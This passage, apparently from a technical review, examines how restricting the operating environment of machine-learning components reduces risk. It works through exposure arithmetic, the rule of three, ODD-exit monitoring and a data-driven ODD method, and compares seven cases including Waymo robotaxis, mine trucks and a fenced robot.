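Only the first three restrict the operating environment. SMIRK is a research demonstration, so its developers' reason only approximates what a manufacturer might say about certification. The reasons involving cost and liability concern other kinds of restriction. These studies contain no direct statement that companies limit operating environments to save money or avoid lawsuits, though they may well do so.

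The reasons are also hard to separate. Excluding night driving, for example, removes some hazards, reduces the number of tests and shortens the safety case. An engineer who says "we excluded it for safety" may be right even if the company made the decision because of cost. Interviewers could learn more by asking what evidence would persuade the company to lift a restriction, and who would have to agree.

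Users' trust also matters in heavy industry. Tan and Hoffmann (2026), in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, draw on their experience as researchers at ABB, which sells automation equipment. They write that plant operators and maintenance technicians will switch off a system the first time it gives a wrong answer they can't explain. A supplier therefore has a commercial reason to avoid conditions where its product makes mistakes, even harmless ones. Tan and Hoffmann recommend caution in building AI into machines and suggest combining it with physical models, but their recommendations don't include limiting its use to conditions in which developers have tested it.

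They also describe circumstances that would make such a limit hard to maintain. Manufacturers adapt machines of the same type to individual purposes, so data from one machine may not apply directly to another. Owners overhaul their plants every few years without updating the engineering data. A factory can therefore control who enters and how the machines are arranged but still have an outdated description of the conditions in which its learned component works. Schemes to certify the quality and trustworthiness of AI are not widely used in industry, which Tan and Hoffmann attribute mainly to the administrative work involved.

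No survey appears to have counted how many developers of safety-critical products restrict the environment where their products operate, or why they do so. General surveys of AI developers can't answer these questions, because "safety" means different things to different people. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) reports that software practitioners who were asked about AI safety talked about invented answers, privacy leaks, bias and unreliable output. A useful survey would have to ask about a specific function, the injuries it could cause and the place where it operates, so that answers about chatbots aren't mixed with answers about emergency brakes.

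## How a controlled environment reduces exposure, and where the cases differ

Companies restrict where their machines work for reasons of safety, cost and certification, which are hard to tell apart in practice. The safety reason has a clear enough form to check with arithmetic. It rests on three premises:

1. Learned components fail mostly in conditions that their developers did not anticipate.
2. Control over the environment makes those conditions rarer.
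3. Developers can test the conditions that remain.

### Exposure times failure rate

Risk here means dangerous failures per operating hour. The calculation follows the error formula for the hand detector, with the unanticipated conditions as a separate term:

R = Σₖ pₖ fₖ + p_U f_U

Here pₖ is the share of hours in known condition k, and fₖ is the number of failures per hour there. The last term covers all unanticipated conditions together. Controlling the environment reduces p_U, the share of hours in such conditions, but doesn't change f_U, the number of failures per hour in them, because the network is no better at handling them.

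The figures in this example are invented:

| | Open environment | Controlled environment |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per hour from known conditions | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Share of hours in unanticipated conditions | 1% | 0.001% |
| Failures per hour during those conditions | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Failures per hour from unanticipated conditions | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Total failures per hour | 1.01 in 10,000 | 1.1 in a million |

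The total falls by a factor of about 92. A machine running continuously would fail about once every 13 months in the open and about once a century in the controlled environment.

After this improvement, known conditions account for 91% of the remaining risk. Stricter control of the environment could remove at most the other 9%, so the developers would gain more by improving the network's performance in known conditions. Because the risk from known conditions would remain however strict the control becomes, the machine would stay at SIL 1 when measured against the bands of IEC 61508.

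Controlling the environment helps much less if the known conditions are themselves dangerous. If they contributed one failure in 10,000 hours, the same fence would only halve the total failure rate, from about two in 10,000 hours to one.

### Do failures concentrate in unanticipated conditions?

Lohn disputes both parts of the common claim that neural networks are brittle, working well within certain limits and breaking down outside them. Even within the limits, image classifiers made far more errors than safety standards allow. To examine what happens outside them, he degraded a thousand photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkness and covered patches, each at ten strengths. The accuracy of five standard networks mostly declined gradually. Many small patches scattered over the picture, like snowflakes, reduced accuracy more than one large patch of the same total area.

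Lohn also cites results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser. It got 3% of the words wrong in one set of newspaper text read aloud, 23% with Indian accents and 43% with simulated noise. People got 5%, 22% and 31% wrong. These systems are old, and newer ones would probably do better, but the results suggest that conditions don't divide sharply into known and unanticipated.

Lohn proposes several grades of unfamiliarity, from "in-distribution" to "very far" outside the training data. Certifiers would estimate how often each grade occurs and require a matching level of performance. Under this approach, controlling the environment can help with small departures from the training data as well as surprises. Fixed lamps above a press, for example, keep every image close to the training images.

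The incidents in the earlier cases give the first premise only modest support. Waymo's developers had certainly expected school buses, and Western Australia's code of practice had already listed the hazards behind several mine incidents. But a few published incidents can't establish failure rates, and most conditions look foreseeable in hindsight.

The argument still holds with a weaker premise. Controlling the environment lowers the risk whenever it removes conditions in which the failure rate is above average, whether or not anyone anticipated them. For example, the weather limits that Waymo tightened after the San Antonio flood reduced exposure to a hazard already known by then.

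Evidence for the second premise is mostly indirect, because no operator appears to publish a count of unanticipated conditions. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a white paper hosted by the University of Queensland, cites an analysis of haul truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine, where the incident rate fell by more than 90% over the four years in which it introduced driverless trucks. The analysis included both staffed and driverless trucks. Like BHP's own figure for near misses, it can't be used to separate the effect of access control from the effect of the trucks.

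### How many observations a small share requires

The controlled machine is as safe as calculated only if unanticipated conditions make up no more than 0.001% of its operating hours. To check this, the developers could inspect a random sample of moments and compare each with their list of known conditions. They only need to recognise a missing condition when it appears, not predict it.

Suppose they inspect n independent moments and find nothing unanticipated. If such conditions fill a share p of the time, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

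(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is also why 299 staged encounters without a miss would support the 1% target for the train's obstacle detector. For a share of 0.001%, the developers need 3/0.00001, or about 300,000, observations without an unanticipated condition. If they find one, they need about 474,000 observations in total.

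A single machine that makes one observation per hour would take 34 years to collect 300,000, but a large fleet could collect them quickly. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), so it completes 300,000 in just over four days. But these trips are far from independent, because all the cars in a city drive through the same storm. If each city yielded only one independent observation a day, which is an extreme assumption, the 11 markets Waymo served in May 2026 would take 75 years to reach 300,000.

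The inspection also has to be good enough to catch unanticipated conditions. If inspectors recognise only one in ten, 300,000 clean observations support an upper limit of 0.01% on the share of such conditions, ten times the intended limit. The same applies in medicine, where *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers to ask how thoroughly a drug trial looked for side effects when it finds none.

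The example also assumes that f_U, the failure rate in unanticipated conditions, is 0.01 per hour. Without this assumption, the developers would have to show directly that unanticipated conditions cause less than one failure in 10 million hours, which would take 30 million hours without such a failure. With it, they can observe conditions instead of failures, which takes only 300,000 hours. But nobody can measure f_U in advance. If the machine failed once an hour in unanticipated conditions, the total failure rate would be 1.1 per 100,000 hours, ten times higher than claimed.

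The relative benefit is more certain, because a thousandfold cut in exposure reduces this part of the risk a thousandfold whatever the value of f_U, provided the cut doesn't change f_U. A developer can therefore have good reason to believe that a fence helps a great deal without being able to prove that the machine meets a particular limit.

### Leaving the limits unnoticed

Stated limits reduce exposure only if someone or something detects when the machine crosses them. Suppose a machine leaves its ODD once in 1,000 hours and stays outside for an hour, or 0.1% of its time. A monitor that immediately detects 99% of these exits reduces the share to 0.001%, the maximum allowed in the example. If it detects only 90%, the share is 0.01%, and unanticipated conditions may contribute as much risk as all the known ones.

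*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* works through a safety argument whose top claim is that a car causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. Monitoring has to detect the exit, and the car then has to reach a minimal risk condition, for example by stopping in a suitable place. A separate claim is that detecting the exit triggers this manoeuvre. Detection did not trigger the manoeuvre in San Antonio, where the Waymo car detected the floodwater but drove on at reduced speed.

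Developers also need evidence that detectors for unfamiliar inputs work. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of the field, therefore covers both how these detectors can support a safety case and how developers can assure them.

The most practical approach is to choose limits that a simple device can check. A light sensor could switch off an emergency brake at dusk, and a thermometer can block fast charging in a cold battery. Engineers can develop both devices with conventional methods. This works less well for conditions that no simple sensor can detect, such as a flooded street or a group of people behaving strangely.

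An operator can watch the conditions instead, but may react too late. In November 2026, several robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco during a storm and caused traffic jams. Waymo temporarily paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*), but too late to keep those cars out of the flooding.

### Change inside the boundary

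Conditions can also change while the boundary stays the same, as when batteries age or road authorities close lanes. According to NHTSA, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into freeway construction zones six times in April 2026, five of them on the same day. The authorities had planned these closures in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

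A site with one owner can manage changes to its layout better, because nobody may move a road or a shelf without permission. But the site's records still have to match its actual layout, which they did not at the unmarked intersection where a driverless truck collided with a water cart.

Slow change also makes old observations less useful. If the developers trust only the past year's data, they need all 300,000 clean observations within that year, which would take 34 machines running continuously. They may also have to start again after a change of supplier or layout. The usual remedy is to monitor the quantities that drift, such as a cell's remaining capacity, and repeat the tests when one of them passes a set value, but this misses changes in anything that isn't monitored.

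### When the barrier fails

Suppose the fence in the example fails for 0.1% of hours, about nine hours a year, and the share of unanticipated conditions returns to 1% during those hours. The failures add 0.001% to the yearly share, doubling it. The fence therefore has to be very dependable to deliver the calculated benefit.

The true effect may be worse, because barriers often fail when people are nearby. If the failure brings repair staff into the area for half of those nine hours, and the developers never considered that people might be there, the share rises to about 0.05% and the total risk to about six failures in a million hours. In the near miss that DMIRS investigated, the communications failure that stopped the trucks also led two operators to approach them on foot.

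According to Australia's Mining Monthly, mines often try to keep staffed and driverless machines apart but make an exception for excavators, because no manufacturer has successfully automated loading. The most controlled area of a mine therefore still has an excavator operator working where trucks reverse.

Engineers can answer part of this objection with ordinary safety methods. A gate lock rated PL d fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, far less often than the fence in this calculation. Rules that people must follow, such as the entry procedure that supervisors skipped at a conventional mine, have no such rating.

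### Fewer rare events to learn from

A machine that seldom encounters rare conditions provides little data about them. In the example, a fleet that runs for a million hours in the open spends 10,000 of them in unanticipated conditions and fails about 100 times. The developers can study these failures and add the conditions behind them to the known ones. In the controlled environment, the same fleet spends ten hours in unanticipated conditions and probably never fails in them. The developers learn almost nothing about the conditions they excluded, and the staff get little practice handling them.

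The network could get worse if each round of retraining uses only orderly data collected inside the fence. But f_U would have to rise a thousandfold to cancel the benefit. With a tenfold rise, the total failure rate would be about two per million hours, 50 times lower than in the open.

The missing experience matters most when the company wants to lift the restrictions. Lohn says that approving a product for limited use and then observing it is an established way to gain confidence in it. He says this suits autonomous vehicles better than nuclear power plants, where a single complete failure could do enormous harm. But each expansion brings conditions that the earlier record doesn't cover, as Waymo found on the freeways.

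Developers can collect the missing experience by driving in the excluded conditions with a trained person at the wheel, staging rare events on a test track or simulating them. All three methods are better at covering conditions that someone has anticipated than those no one has, although supervised driving on public roads also produces surprises.

### Deriving operating conditions from data

Experts usually define an ODD early in a project, when they may not yet understand how the conditions depend on one another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the ODD afterwards from recorded conditions. This matters to the exposure argument because the method ties the ODD's boundary to the evidence and can also serve as a monitor.

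Each recorded condition is a point in a space with one dimension for every measured quantity, such as altitude or speed. The method places a bell-shaped function around each point xᵢ. This function gives any other condition x a local affinity between 0 and 1:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

The matrix Σᵢ determines the width of the bell in each dimension. The algorithm calculates the widths from the typical distance between neighbouring points, so the bells bridge ordinary gaps in the data. Isolated points get narrower bells and have less influence. The overall affinity combines the local values:

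α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

If two recorded points give a condition local affinities of 0.5 and 0.4 and all others give it zero, its overall affinity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The condition belongs to the ODD if this value reaches a threshold.

Developers set the threshold using recorded conditions they held back. They decide what share of normal conditions the ODD may wrongly exclude, for example 10%, and the method finds a threshold that meets this limit on average. The guarantee applies only if future conditions are statistically similar to the held-back ones. Developers can also supply points that must lie outside the ODD. The algorithm then shrinks the bells that contribute most at those points until the affinity at each point is below a chosen limit.

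Christensen and colleagues tried the method on two parts of an aircraft collision avoidance system, one that advises pilots to climb or descend and one that advises them to turn. They had 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part. The true ODD was known for both parts, so they could check the results with a million test points for each.

More than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the true ODD, compared with 79% of all test points in the vertical case and 74% in the horizontal case. But the method accepted at most 63% and 66% of the points inside the true ODD, respectively, because the recorded flights didn't cover large parts of it. With a threshold that allows 10% false exclusions, these figures fell to 59% and 46%. This doesn't contradict the 10% limit, which applies to conditions like those in the records.

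A simpler way to draw a boundary is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the points. However, it can include dangerous combinations that lie between safe ones. To test this, the researchers removed a region in which two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other in height and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. They then measured how often each method wrongly accepted points from that region.

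| Method | Wrongly accepted points |
|---|---|
| Convex hull | 54.7% |
| New method | 4.2% |
| New method, with points from the region marked as excluded | 0.55% |

The method did worse on an artificial problem with five dimensions and only 1,000 recorded points. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it wrongly accepted 86% of the points outside the ODD. Adjusting the threshold to the data greatly reduced such errors in a separate test. Still, the result suggests the method would be hard to apply to a street scene, which takes far more than five numbers to describe.

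According to Christensen and colleagues, the method's main limitation is that it finds where the data are dense, which may differ from where operation is safe. A dangerous condition stays inside the ODD if it appears in the data and nobody marks it as excluded. The researchers have not tested how well the method works when labels are wrong or when the data shift between development and use. The method also considers only the quantities that someone chose to record, so it cannot distinguish dark gloves from light ones if nobody records the colour of workers' gloves.

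When used as a monitor, the affinity can give a gradual warning before a machine reaches its limits. But a strict threshold with 10% false exclusions and one check a minute would raise a false alarm every ten minutes on average. A looser threshold would cause fewer interruptions but let the machine go further from the recorded conditions before anyone intervened.

### The seven cases compared

| Case | Main standard | What is learned | Who enforces the limits | Safe state | Main remaining exposure |
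|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery estimator | ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Estimate of the charge | Battery electronics, for voltage and temperature | Charging stopped; harder to reach while driving | Ageing cells |
| Emergency brake (SMIRK) | ISO 21448 | Pedestrian detection and the filter for unfamiliar inputs | Nobody | Brake inactive, with the driver in control | Dusk, bad weather and unfamiliar clothing |
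| Robotaxi | UL 4600, with permits or type approval | Perception and other parts of the driving software | The operator and the permitting authority | Stopped, unless the car blocks traffic | Floods, closures and hand signals on permitted roads |
| Aircraft functions | DO-178C; ED-324 in draft | Mainly aids for pilots, such as sign detection | Pilots, or a runtime monitor | Aid switched off; the aircraft must keep flying | Worn or snow-covered signs |
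| Driverless trains | IEC 62267 for metros; EN 50126, EN 50129 and EN 50716 | Obstacle detection on open track | The metro operator; on open track, largely nobody | Stopped, except in a tunnel fire | People and objects on open track |
| Mine trucks | ISO 17757 | Little that people's safety depends on | The mining company | Stopped and suspended | People near trucks after a communications failure |
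| Fenced robot (Digit) | ISO 10218 and ISO 13849 | Balance and movement | The customer, with a barrier and gate | At rest without power, after a controlled stop | Someone entering before the robot has stopped |

Control is strictest where one organisation owns the whole site. A metro, mine or warehouse operator can decide who enters and keep everyone else out. Waymo decides where its cars go, but it can't control floods, road crews or other drivers. SMIRK has the narrowest written ODD of all the cases, but nothing in the car enforces it.

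These strictly controlled sites also rely least on learned components for people's safety. Conventional signalling, access rules and barriers protect people there. The sites are good evidence that control reduces danger, but little evidence that it makes a learned safety function dependable enough. The battery estimator is a closer test of the second claim, because errors in its network can contribute to a hazard and ordinary electronics limit some of its inputs, but its published tests did not cover charging.

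The cases also differ because their safe states differ. Where stopping is harmless, a monitor can trigger a stop on almost any doubtful input, and operators can accept many false alarms because each one only loses some time. An airliner cannot stop in flight, and hundreds of stopped robotaxis can obstruct a city, so these systems have to keep working in more of the conditions that their developers would prefer to exclude. A safe state gives no protection when a problem goes undetected, which is why a missed pedestrian remains the central hazard for SMIRK.

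Waymo has less control over its environment than Digit's operators do, but it gathers more evidence, collecting millions of miles a month on streets it controls only slightly. Even if nobody had observed an unanticipated condition in Digit's 65,000 hours of work, the rule of three would only support the claim that the share of such conditions is below about 0.005%, five times the figure in the invented example. The fence makes that share less important, but Agility designed Digit 5 to work without one, so the same uncertainty would directly affect the safety of people nearby.
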